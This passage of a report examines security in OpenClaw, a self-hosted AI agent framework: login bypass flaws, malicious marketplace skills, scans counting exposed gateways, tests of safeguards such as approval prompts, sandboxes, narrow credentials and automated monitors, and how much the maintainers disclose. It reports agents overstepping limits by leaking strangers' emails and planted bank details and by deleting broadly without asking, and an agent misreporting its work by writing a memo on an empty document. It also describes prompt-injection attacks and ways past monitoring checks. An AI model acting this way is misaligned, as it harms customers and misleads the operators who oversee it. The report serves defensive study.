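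GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the same mistaken assumption in the part of OpenClaw that receives messages from BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage. Anyone who could reach the proxy could send the agent fake messages without knowing the password. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026) recorded a way around the trusted-proxy setting itself. Because a forwarding header is only text, a stranger could write a loopback address into it, and the gateway could accept that address as the true origin. OpenClaw's documentation tells operators to make the proxy overwrite incoming headers, because a proxy that only adds to them passes on the forged address.

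Operators bear less responsibility for this flaw than for choosing the password "a". Placing a web server in front of a private program is a common technique, and an operator who did so in early January had kept the recommended loopback setting. That operator had no warning that the proxy had cancelled the login, and the maintainers were in a much better position to know how their own check worked. Operators bear more of the responsibility after 26 January, when they could have installed the repair, though only if they had heard about it.

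### What the security audit repairs

OpenClaw's "openclaw security audit" command inspects an installation and lists its weaknesses. The May documentation recommends running it regularly, especially after any change to the settings or the network. A "deep" version also tries to contact the running gateway, and a "fix" version makes some repairs.

The command makes only a few repairs, and the maintainers describe its scope as "intentionally narrow". It changes common open group-chat policies so only listed groups or senders can use the agent. It turns back on the removal of sensitive data from logs. It also tightens the permissions on files that hold settings and stored data, so other accounts on the same computer cannot read them.

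The command reports the more dangerous problems without changing them:

- a gateway that outsiders can reach with a weak login or none;
- remote control of the agent's browser;
- chat rooms in which strangers can trigger powerful tools;
- commands that run without approval;
- plugins that load without an explicit list of permitted ones;
- a sandbox that the operator has configured but never switched on.

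The last item catches a mistake that an operator could easily miss, since the settings file would fully describe a sandbox that does nothing. The audit also identifies blocking rules that have no effect. For example, an operator might try to block a dangerous shell command by name, but the rule checks only the names of the framework's own commands, not the text of shell commands.

A program that changed these settings unasked might cause damage, since closing the network port could cut the operator off from the agent and switching on approvals could halt an overnight job. But leaving the settings alone leaves the decisions that need the most knowledge to operators who may not have it. The May documentation calls the finding about unrestricted commands "a broad posture warning, not proof of a bug" and advises operators to tighten the setting only when their threat model requires it. A hobbyist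 is unlikely to have written a threat model, which is an assessment of who might attack and how.

The audit also bears on responsibility because it can show what an operator knew. An operator who ran it, saw that the gateway was open to the internet and left it open can hardly claim not to have known. Operators can suppress particular findings, but by October the audit still reported that suppressions were active, so a later reader of its output could tell that someone had chosen to suppress a warning.

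### Malicious skills

The audit mainly checks the operator's own settings, but an operator can also introduce risk by installing a skill. In early 2026, according to *Known Vulnerabilities*, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and nobody reviewed the submissions.

Criminals soon uploaded fake skills. Fortune (2026) reported that the group OpenSourceMalware had found 14, uploaded within days, that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. *Known Vulnerabilities* summarises several larger studies. In one, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and identified 341 (about 12%) as malicious. Of these, 335 installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs, and the attackers uploaded them within 72 hours at the end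 of January. The 12% therefore reflects one burst of uploads and may be a poor guide to the marketplace a month earlier or later.

Other companies reached very different figures. Snyk checked 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace and confirmed malicious content in 76, or about 2%. Bitdefender put the number at nearly 900, about a fifth of all packages. The companies examined different collections at different times and may have defined "malicious" differently. Snyk also found security flaws in 1,467 skills, or 36%, and people often quote that percentage as if it counted malicious skills. CyberDesserts, for instance, presents it as the share with a prompt injection risk. *Known Vulnerabilities* gives a fuller account, in which the figure covers security flaws in general, which would include careless mistakes. Both are second-hand accounts of Snyk's work.

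The share of hostile skills in the catalogue also doesn't measure what share of operators were harmed, because a hostile skill does no harm unless someone installs it. One popular hostile skill can do more harm than hundreds that few people install. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, describes how Cisco tested a skill named "What Would Elon Do?". Cisco's scanner found nine security problems, two of them critical. The skill silently sent data to an outside server and contained instructions meant to get the model past its safety rules. Somebody had pushed it to the top of the public ranking, so operators who treated popularity as a sign of quality would have been more likely to install it.

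The project responded within weeks. In February, according to *Known Vulnerabilities*, it began checking uploads with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and rescanning active skills every day in case an author altered one after approval. It now automatically hides a skill after three separate complaints. OpenClaw (2026) announced in the notes for a test release at the end of March that serious findings from its built-in code scanner would block the installation of plugins, and of the extra software some skills need, unless the operator overrode the block. The May documentation describes ordinary skill downloads from ClawHub as a separate process.

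These measures moved part of the vetting from the operator to the marketplace, where one check can protect everyone. They cannot catch everything, because a skill consists largely of instructions in ordinary language. A conventional scanner looks for malicious code, so it would miss a sentence that tells the agent to include its passwords in a report. A careful operator could read the instructions before installing a skill, but most people will not reread them after every update.

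### Counting exposed instances

The internet scans measure how many gateways strangers could reach. A scanning company sends a connection request to each public internet address on a chosen port, often 18789, which OpenClaw uses by default. When something answers, the scanner compares the reply with a fingerprint of the software, such as the title of its control page or the small icon in a browser tab, and counts the matches. Scanning does not require logging in, and it usually reveals nothing about what the agent can do.

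Censys counted 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026. Less than a week earlier, the count had been about 1,000. Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". The project had just changed its name to OpenClaw, so the search would have missed installations that already displayed the new title.

Cruz, who works for the security company Bitsight, scanned port 18789 across the whole internet every day from 27 January to 8 February and found more than 30,000 distinct instances. That total includes servers that were online for only a day or two, so it exceeds the number online on any one day.

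SecurityScorecard's researchers found 24,034 instances by searching page titles, then 40,214 within the same 24 hours by matching icons. Some of that increase was real growth, but the change of method makes it impossible to say how much. A few days later the company's count exceeded 135,000, which *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) described as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. *Known Vulnerabilities* attributes the larger number to "expanded detection", which suggests that the method had changed again.

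The two figures from late March are the hardest to reconcile because both come from Censys. Claw Times, reposting a VentureBeat article, reports that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks checked Censys during an interview and saw almost 500,000 instances, up from 230,000 a week before. CyberDesserts searched Censys on 31 March and found 63,070, about an eighth as many.

| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | Source and method |
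|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, two page titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Cruz, daily scans of one port, running total |
| Early February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, browser icons |
| By 12 February | More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, as reported by Constantinescu |
| Late March | Almost 500,000 | Maor's live Censys search, as reported by Claw Times |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, Censys search of four ports |

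CyberDesserts published its query, which accepted only services that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and had contacted since 30 March. A looser search could return old records, count one machine several times under different names, or include pages that merely mention OpenClaw. Any of these could have inflated the figure of 500,000, but confirming that would require Maor's query. The lower figure is biased downward because it covers only four ports that OpenClaw uses. It leaves out gateways behind a reverse proxy on an ordinary web port, including the kind of set-up in which the local-trust flaw arose.

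CyberDesserts compares its own count with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks, as operators responded to the publicity. The comparison is weak because the two companies used different scanning systems. Maor's two readings, both from Censys, show the total doubling in a week in the same month. SecurityScorecard researcher Jeremy Turner observed in February, in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, that exposure was growing, whereas it normally shrinks after the first scan for a flaw as people install patches. The rapid rise in late January is well established, since Censys and Bitsight each saw it with their own scanners, but it is unclear whether exposure rose or fell after February.

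Even a single company's figures can be hard to use. SecurityScorecard updated its numbers every 15 minutes, and its report mixes values from different moments and methods. It gives 42,900 unique addresses in one place and 4,574 in a passage on icon matching. The shares it lists for hosting companies in that smaller group add up to more than 150%. It also links 53,300 exposed instances to earlier data breaches, more than the total number of addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, based on an earlier version, puts the breach figure at 549 and counts 28,663 addresses for the 40,214 instances. Those last two numbers can both be correct, because one address can host several instances.

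The scans support the claim that tens of thousands of gateways were reachable in February and March 2026, but not a precise total. They don't cover the December software, which is several versions newer and has different login rules. The share of all installations that were reachable is also unknown, because nobody knows how many agents run only on loopback.

### From exposure to a break-in

A gateway that can be reached from the internet may still have a login. Censys found that most of the instances it saw required a token before a visitor could view or control anything. *Known Vulnerabilities* cites the security company JFrog's finding that 93.4% of publicly reachable instances had a critical flaw that let visitors bypass the login. Both findings can be true, since a login page looks the same from outside whether or not it can be bypassed. But the guide attributes the bypass to the proxy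 flaw, which O'Reilly had repaired two weeks before the date the guide gives for JFrog's result. If that is right, the percentage must describe mostly old installations or badly configured gateways.

Old installations were common. SecurityScorecard read the titles of 23,505 control pages and found that 78% still carried the name Clawdbot or Moltbot, both of which the project had dropped by 30 January. Those versions probably lacked the security fixes released at the end of that month. Cruz noticed that the number of Moltbot instances kept increasing after the name changed, and he could not explain why anyone was installing an old version.

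SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the instances as vulnerable to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run programs on the machine. Infosecurity Magazine had earlier reported 63% of deployments as "vulnerable". Researchers usually assign such labels by matching the software version against a list of known flaws, without trying to break in, and some flaws need more than an open port. The best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253, required the operator to click a malicious link, which made the control page send its login token to the attacker. Because the attack worked through the operator's own browser, it also succeeded against gateways that listened only on loopback, which internet scans cannot find. Whether a gateway was visible to scans therefore did not determine whether its operator was vulnerable to this attack.

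Attackers were nonetheless looking for open gateways. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on port 18789 and received the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried to manipulate the model with text, while the more skilled ones ignored the model and tried to get past the login or run commands directly. On 31 March, CyberDesserts found 9,993 addresses probing that port in data from the monitoring company GreyNoise, which classed 3,282 as malicious. Other software also uses the port, so some of this traffic was not aimed at OpenClaw. Scans for exposed instances may also count decoys. SecurityScorecard says its instances "aren't test instances or honeypots", but an icon and a page title are not enough to confirm that.

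Closing the port removes an agent from the scans and protects it from these direct attempts but, as CyberDesserts emphasises, leaves the other risks in place. An agent on loopback can still read a hostile email, run a malicious skill or delete the wrong records. As far as the published accounts show, none of the four operators described earlier was harmed or harmed anyone else through an open gateway.

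CyberDesserts found about half of its instances on the Chinese cloud services Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. SecurityScorecard, which saw a similar concentration in a few hosting companies, suspects that people are reusing insecure installation templates on a large scale. If so, whoever wrote a popular template chose the settings for thousands of operators, and a hosting company that offers one to its customers has taken on part of the maintainers' role. Cruz offers a simpler explanation, that individuals rent a five-dollar server and open the gateway themselves to use it from their phones. Telling whether a template or an operator opened a gateway would take the installation records, which only the operator or the hosting company is likely to have.

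## Tests of the safeguards an operator can add

An operator who has closed the gateway to the internet still needs other safeguards. Working alone, they can write rules into the agent's instruction file, choose a stronger model, or require approval for each action. They can also limit the agent to listed tools and contacts, confine it to a sandbox or a separate machine, give it accounts with narrow permissions, or have a second program check its actions. Researchers tested several of these measures in 2026, in one case with more than a thousand people.

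A safeguard can protect the operator and still do little for anyone else. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, each on its own virtual machine, while twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The isolation kept the agents away from the researchers' own computers, but one agent still gave someone other than its operator a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another agent passed on a Social Security number and bank details that the researchers had invented and planted in the operator's email. The virtual machines could not have prevented either leak, because handling email was part of the agents' job.

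These agents had unrestricted access to the command line and no limits on their tools, so agents set up more carefully might have done better. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and do not estimate how often agents fail. They also report attacks that the agents resisted.

### Written rules and stronger models

An operator can add a rule to the instruction file in a minute. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing such rules. It gave OpenClaw, running the model GLM-5, 140 hostile tasks in seven categories of twenty, including prompt injection, leaked passwords and malicious skills. Two people judged each run and counted it as a success only if the safeguard blocked the threat without disrupting legitimate work.

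Liu and colleagues built ClawKeeper, which combines written rules with checks in code and a second agent that watches the first, and they wrote the tasks used to test it. ClawKeeper succeeded in 85 to 90% of the tasks, while existing safety add-ons that work mainly through instructions to the agent succeeded in 45 to 70% of those in the categories they covered. The main comparison does not include OpenClaw without safeguards, so the model might have refused many of the tasks without any rules. Liu and colleagues judge written rules to be the weakest part of their system, because the effect depends on how the rules are worded and whether the model follows them, but the main comparison scores ClawKeeper only as a whole.

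Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*. They ran 34 test tasks with the model MiniMax M2.1 and no sandbox. In one task, the agent received an empty document and wrote a memo as if it had read the contents. Storing an instruction in the agent's memory to put honesty before finishing the task substantially reduced this kind of deception, although they give no figure.

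The agent behaved safely in 58.9% of the 34 tasks. It failed every task with ambiguous instructions, because it guessed what the user meant and took drastic steps, such as broad deletions, without asking. Such failures can happen without an attacker. Hu and colleagues also show why a modest failure rate matters for an agent that runs all day. If each task has a probability p of an unsafe outcome and the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe outcome in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, that probability is about 92% over 50 tasks, which a busy agent can get through in a day or two. Real tasks are not fully independent, since they share a model and a configuration.

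Where the operator puts a rule also matters. Context compaction removed the rule that Yue had typed into the conversation. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction amnesia". OpenClaw adds AGENTS.md to the model's input on every turn, so a rule there should survive compaction. But the file is still only text, and the agent can edit it. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), attempts to plant lasting hostile instructions in OpenClaw's instruction and memory files succeeded 53 to 87% of the time across four models. In one of the other agent programs, the rate stayed below 30% with all four.

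Paying for a stronger model is nearly as easy as writing a rule, and it may do much more to prevent prompt injection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With no approval prompts or automated checks, the attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model ran in its own company's coding program, so the test does not fully separate the model's effect from that of the software around it. The test also gives little evidence of how either model would perform in OpenClaw.

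A good model can still be inconsistent. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents with the same operator and model, Claude Opus 4.6, received the same request from a stranger to move a file. One refused and the other complied. The agents later discussed what had happened, without anyone telling them to, and agreed to be more cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the model behind the gym cancellation and the deleted PocketOS database.

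### Approval prompts

The largest experiment tested whether people notice a dangerous request for approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

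Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused only six that it let through, so using both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more. Anthropic sells the product and published the result when it made auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and the solo developer would probably look harder at a command aimed at the customer database. But that developer would also see many more prompts than the testers did, and the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that attention declines quickly.

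In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone does not show that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to think harder about a whole plan than about each step.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven. The small number of prompts and their plain descriptions of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved,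 may explain the better result, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about each action separately. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is imperfect because Yan later recruited extra participants for the standing-rule group alone. All groups reported a strong sense of control, so an operator's confidence is poor evidence that the prompts are working.

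People also seem to scrutinise agents less as the months pass. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people in public software projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones, while comments became fewer and shorter. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, some of the extra approvals were reasonable.

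Some users switch on automatic approval instead of answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research in which few people read or understood permission screens, and argues that agents make the problem worse because a prompt may leave out what the person needs to know. For example, a request to send an email looks harmless to an operator who doesn't know that the agent has just opened another customer's records.

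These results support reserving approval prompts for a few serious actions, such as deleting records or publishing a post, and describing the consequences in plain words. The prompts protect strangers only if the operator notices that someone else will bear the loss and cares enough to refuse. MJ Rathbun's operator, who usually told the agent to answer comments by itself, might well have approved the attack on Shambaugh without reading it.

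### Allowlists, sandboxes and separate machines

An allowlist names the tools, commands or contacts an agent may use and blocks everything else. Unlike an approval prompt, it doesn't depend on someone paying attention when the agent acts, but the list has to be right. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on two commercial agents, carried out in 2025 with their makers' cooperation. One agent had a list of permitted commands that its developers considered safe, but some of them could do more than the developers realised. A hobbyist who copies a list from a forum is unlikely to catch a mistake that a professional team missed.

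Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research also reviewed OpenClaw's design in February 2026. OpenClaw's lists apply at several levels, including the whole installation, one agent, one session and one tool, and the rules for which level takes precedence are complicated. An operator can therefore write a valid policy that permits something they meant to block, and an audit may miss the mistake because it has no way to check the policy against the operator's intent. Users also weaken such lists for convenience. By June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rule to permit shell commands, according to Anthropic, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

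A list of approved contacts is easier to get right than a list of commands, because an email address is either on it or not. In the analysis by Van hamme and colleagues, combining such a list with a link filter lowered the risk that the solo developer's customer records would be stolen, while a sandbox alone did not. This mainly benefits the customers, but the agent cannot answer a new customer until the developer adds the address.

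A sandbox or a separate machine mainly protects the operator, by keeping the agent away from the operator's other files. How much it protects other people depends on the network settings. Both commercial agents that the IBM team attacked ran in containers, but neither container blocked outgoing connections or fully separated the agent from sensitive material. A separate computer also doesn't protect anything the operator gives the agent to work with. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* wiped its own email set-up at a stranger's request, and its operator had to reinstall it by hand.

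Confining an agent does not keep it to its task. Several software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more there than anyone had asked. Keeping a useful agent confined also takes continuing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new ability needs its own configuration and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation.

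### Narrow credentials

Limiting what a password or token can do works even if the model misunderstands, the operator is asleep or an attacker has taken over the conversation. Van hamme and colleagues find that a read-only database account lowers the risk score for corrupted bookings from 6 to 3. A hostile web page could also get the agent to run a database query so large that it takes the booking platform down for every customer. They find that a time limit on queries lowers that risk score from 9 to 3. Both settings are in the database, so changing the model or updating OpenClaw does not affect them. The scores are expert ratings, but the PocketOS deletion, which depended on an overly broad token, supports the reasoning.

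These limits protect both the developer and the customers, but only against the actions they forbid. An agent with a read-only account can still read every customer's records, so that limit doesn't prevent the theft scenario. The developer could create an account with access to only a few columns, if the agent can do its work with them. The developer can also set such limits only where the service offers them.

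As a separate measure, people often also give the agent its own accounts. An agent with its own email address cannot embarrass the operator by writing from the operator's, and a stolen password exposes less. Separate accounts may even leave strangers worse off. MJ Rathbun's helped its operator stay anonymous while Shambaugh was trying to find out who was responsible.

### Automated checks

A second model can review each action before it happens. Anthropic tested such a check when it introduced auto mode. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' coding agents, and it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the employee wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the employee had said as permission. Anthropic acknowledges that someone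 who carefully reviews every action may be worse off with the check, and it recommends human review for important systems.

Outside testing and records of real use both partly support the company's figures. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the check and reported the successful ones to Anthropic, which then improved the check. The share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%, and part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

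An operator who uses Anthropic's models through OpenClaw does not get this check automatically, because it is part of Claude Code. ClawKeeper offers a similar function for OpenClaw through a second agent, which Liu and colleagues call the Watcher. Its success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it processed 100 new attacks and updated its own instructions. Running it on the same computer roughly doubles the load, while running it on someone else's server means sending that server the agent's conversations, including any customers' emails. When the Watcher detects something dangerous, it pauses the agent and asks the operator to confirm, so the final decision may again depend on a tired person reading a prompt. It should still interrupt the operator much less often than a system that asks about every action.

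Auto mode compares the agent's actions with what the user authorised, so it suits the solo developer, who never wanted paid bookings cancelled. It is less suited to a case like Andrew's, in which the user may have invited the harm to somebody else by asking about moving up a waiting list.

### Effect and effort

The measures below are ranked by how much they protect the operator and strangers together, with the most protective first. The ranking is a judgement, because the studies measured different things: expert ratings, blocked attacks and the answers people gave to prompts.

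| Safeguard | Protection for the operator | Protection for strangers | Work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Strong against whatever the account forbids | Strong against the same actions | Moderate, mostly once per account |
| Sandbox without network access, permitted recipients and filtered links | Strong | Strong against leaks of their data | High and continuing |
| Automated check | Strong in the makers' own tests | Partial, since the check may follow the operator's wishes | Low if built in, otherwise considerable |
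| Stronger model | Probably strong against prompt injection, uncertain otherwise | The same | Very low |
| Sandbox or separate machine with open internet access | Strong for files kept elsewhere | Little | Moderate |
| Approval prompts for every action | Weak once they become routine | Weak | Low at first, then constant |
| Written rules | Uncertain | Uncertain | Very low |

Most of the tests that used a self-hosted framework used OpenClaw, often in versions from February or March 2026. The software changes so quickly that Shapira and colleagues had to upgrade it during their two-week study, partly because scheduled jobs kept failing. The coding-agent results also become outdated quickly, since OpenAI released a new version of its own automated reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. Narrow credentials depend least on these software changes, which is another reason to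 put them first.

For the solo developer, the easiest useful steps are to use a strong model, give the agent a database account that cannot change records, and set a time limit on queries. None of these prevents the theft of customer data. Preventing it requires the list of recipients and the filter on links, which take more work to set up and make the agent less helpful to new customers. These safeguards are the least convenient for the developer, but they protect customers, who are the people least able to protect themselves.

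## What frameworks and operators document and disclose

The solo developer can choose these safeguards only after learning that a sandbox alone does not protect the customers' records, and the obvious place to learn that is the framework's documentation. Documents are also useful evidence after an accident because they show what the maintainers had told operators by a given date and whether the operator had recorded any decisions. Anyone can read published documents, unlike an agent's private logs, but they show what their writers stated, not how the agent behaved.

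### Where the maintainers draw the boundary

As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports "one trust boundary per gateway", meaning that everyone who controls the agent must trust everyone else who does. In May the boundary was meant for one person with a personal assistant, but by September it could also include a team.

The wider scope did not separate team members from one another. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other people's conversations. A firm can give each colleague a named role with limits, but the maintainers call these roles "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". Tenant isolation is the separation a hosting company keeps between its customers. An employee in a five-person firm might therefore be able to find out what the owner told the agent about pay by asking it. The owner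 can narrow the setting or run separate gateways, which the maintainers advise for people who don't trust each other.

The solo developer has no colleagues, but customers can write to the agent. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. In the May documentation, they told operators never to combine a shared inbox with broad tool access. That rule concerned direct messages in chat services, but the same reasoning applies to a support address connected to a production database. A developer who read all this had fair warning, because the maintainers also called OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment" on the same page and wrote that no set-up is "perfectly secure".

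The trust model also lists findings that the maintainers usually close without action. They include prompt injection that doesn't bypass a login, policy or sandbox, complaints that assume hostile people share one gateway, and the default visibility of sessions. OpenClaw's rules for reporting security flaws, copied in Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.5*, require a reporter to demonstrate an effect on a documented boundary and explain why the report is in scope. The maintainers may close a report as invalid if it lacks either.

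Under these rules, the theft of the solo developer's customer records would not count as a vulnerability in OpenClaw, because the attacker crossed no boundary that OpenClaw's maintainers promise it will enforce. The agent read an email it was allowed to read, ran a query its database account allowed, and sent a message with a tool that the settings allowed.

The maintainers treat the model as untrustworthy where they have promised a boundary. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, is about an agent being able to change the gateway's saved settings. The maintainers rated the flaw "high" because the model "is not a trusted principal". In version 2026.4.23, they replaced a list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones. So it counts as a bug if a hostile email gets the agent to rewrite protected settings, but as a known risk of using the product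 if the email gets it to send out customer records.

This is a defensible way to sort reports, because no maintainer can patch a language model so that it can't be fooled, and the project had many conventional flaws to repair. According to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a public tracker listed more than 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April. More than 100 were rated "high" severity and more than 10 "critical". Newer releases had fixed many of them.

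But a risk that the maintainers don't classify as a flaw will probably never get an advisory or a fixed version number. An operator who installs every update could easily conclude that the agent is safe from hostile mail, although the trust model tells operators to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit what a manipulated model can reach. This warning informs operators of the risk and leaves them to manage it. The platform's customers have no reason to read OpenClaw's documentation, so the warning neither informs them nor leaves the risk for them to manage. Whether it also limits the maintainers' legal liability depends on licences and general law.

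### The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index surveys what the makers of agents publish about them. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found ample information about what agents could do but little about safety. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) narrowed the selection to 30 prominent agents and examined each more closely, recording 45 fields of information such as its maker, tools, approval requirements and safety tests.

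Seven researchers each coded particular fields for all the agents, and a second person checked every entry. The researchers relied on public documents and letters from the companies and did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which gives 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers left 135 of these (56%) empty because they found no public information. They found no results from the maker's own safety tests for 25 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

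Only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying language model. A company with an empty entry may have run tests and kept the results private. The Index uses a different code where the researchers confirmed that something did not exist.

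These percentages do not apply to OpenClaw, which is not among the 30 agents. The Index covers agents that work with minimal set-up and no engineering skill, a criterion meant to exclude development frameworks. Its cutoff date, 31 December 2025, was also only weeks after OpenClaw's launch. Self-hosted frameworks are in one respect easier to audit than most of the surveyed agents, 23 of which are fully closed. OpenClaw's code and the history of its defaults are public, so an outside reviewer was able to check SecurityScorecard's claim about the network setting.

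The gap between documenting a model and documenting an agent also applies to OpenClaw. Its operators often use the same companies' models, and a provider's safety report on a model doesn't cover the tools or memory that OpenClaw adds. Staufer and colleagues also note that when business customers build agents on a platform, the agent is a joint product, but the company running the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. This division is even sharper with OpenClaw, because its maintainers don't know which email plugin, database account and instructions the solo developer has combined, so only the developer can document that agent.

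### A record for the solo developer's agent

IMDA advises that accepting the risks of broad access should be "an intentional decision" and not the result of overlooked defaults. A short deployment record, written before the agent starts work, would show that the operator made such a decision. The draft below assumes the solo developer has adopted the safeguards that did best in the tests. The amounts and periods are examples.

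| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer support emails, investigate booking errors and put fixes on the test server. No cancellations, refunds or changes to live data |
| Responsible person | The developer's name, phone number and an email address that the agent cannot read |
| Software | OpenClaw, the email plugin and the model, each with its version and the date of the last update |
| Who can send it text | The developer over Telegram, and anyone at all by email |
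| Accounts and permissions | Its own support mailbox; a non-administrator account on the workstation; a login for the test server; a read-only database account limited to booking details, with a 30-second limit on queries. The file of production passwords is out of its reach |
| Where it can send data | Existing customers on a list, with links filtered out of replies |
| Actions that need approval | Adding a recipient, installing a skill or plugin, deleting anything on the test server |
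| Spending limit | $100 a month, set in the model provider's account. No access to a payment card |
| Stop procedure | Shut down the gateway. If the workstation is out of reach, cancel the agent's mailbox, database and model passwords from a phone |
| Logs | Copied every day to storage that the agent cannot change, and deleted after 90 days |
| Accepted risk | A customer on the list could still trick the agent into sending them another customer's booking |
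| Next review | After any new account, plugin or major update, and otherwise in three months |

Filling in the same form for the original set-up would have exposed its main weakness. Anyone could send text to the agent, the agent could change the production database, and none of its actions needed approval. These facts come from three different places in the configuration, so an operator who never lists them together may not notice the risk they create together.

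The stop procedure includes a way to cut off the agent's accounts remotely, which would have helped Yue. The contact address is separate from the support mailbox because an agent that answers support mail might otherwise answer a complaint about itself.

The developer should publish only part of the record. Customers need to know that an agent reads their emails, which of their details it can see and how to reach a human. They could then ask for a different arrangement or choose another business. The list of accounts and filters should stay private, since it would help an attacker plan around them.

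A record can also be wrong, because it describes what the operator believes the settings are, and some agents install tools for themselves. An investigator would still have to compare the record with the configuration and the logs.

### Logs that survive an accident

According to the May documentation, OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session on the operator's disk because the agent needs it to continue a conversation. The framework also writes a general log, by default to a temporary folder. IMDA warns that the computer empties this folder at every restart. An operator who restarts the machine to stop a misbehaving agent may therefore destroy part of the evidence. IMDA recommends moving the log to a permanent folder.

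Even complete logs can be hard to use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes agents' logs as long, repetitive and loosely structured. An investigator cannot rely on repeating the request to see what happened, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. An attacker who misuses a trusted agent also leaves entries that look legitimate, since the agent carried out each action under its own name. In the email scenario, the database's log would show an ordinary query from an authorised account. To explain it, the developer would need a log that links the query to the email the agent had just read.

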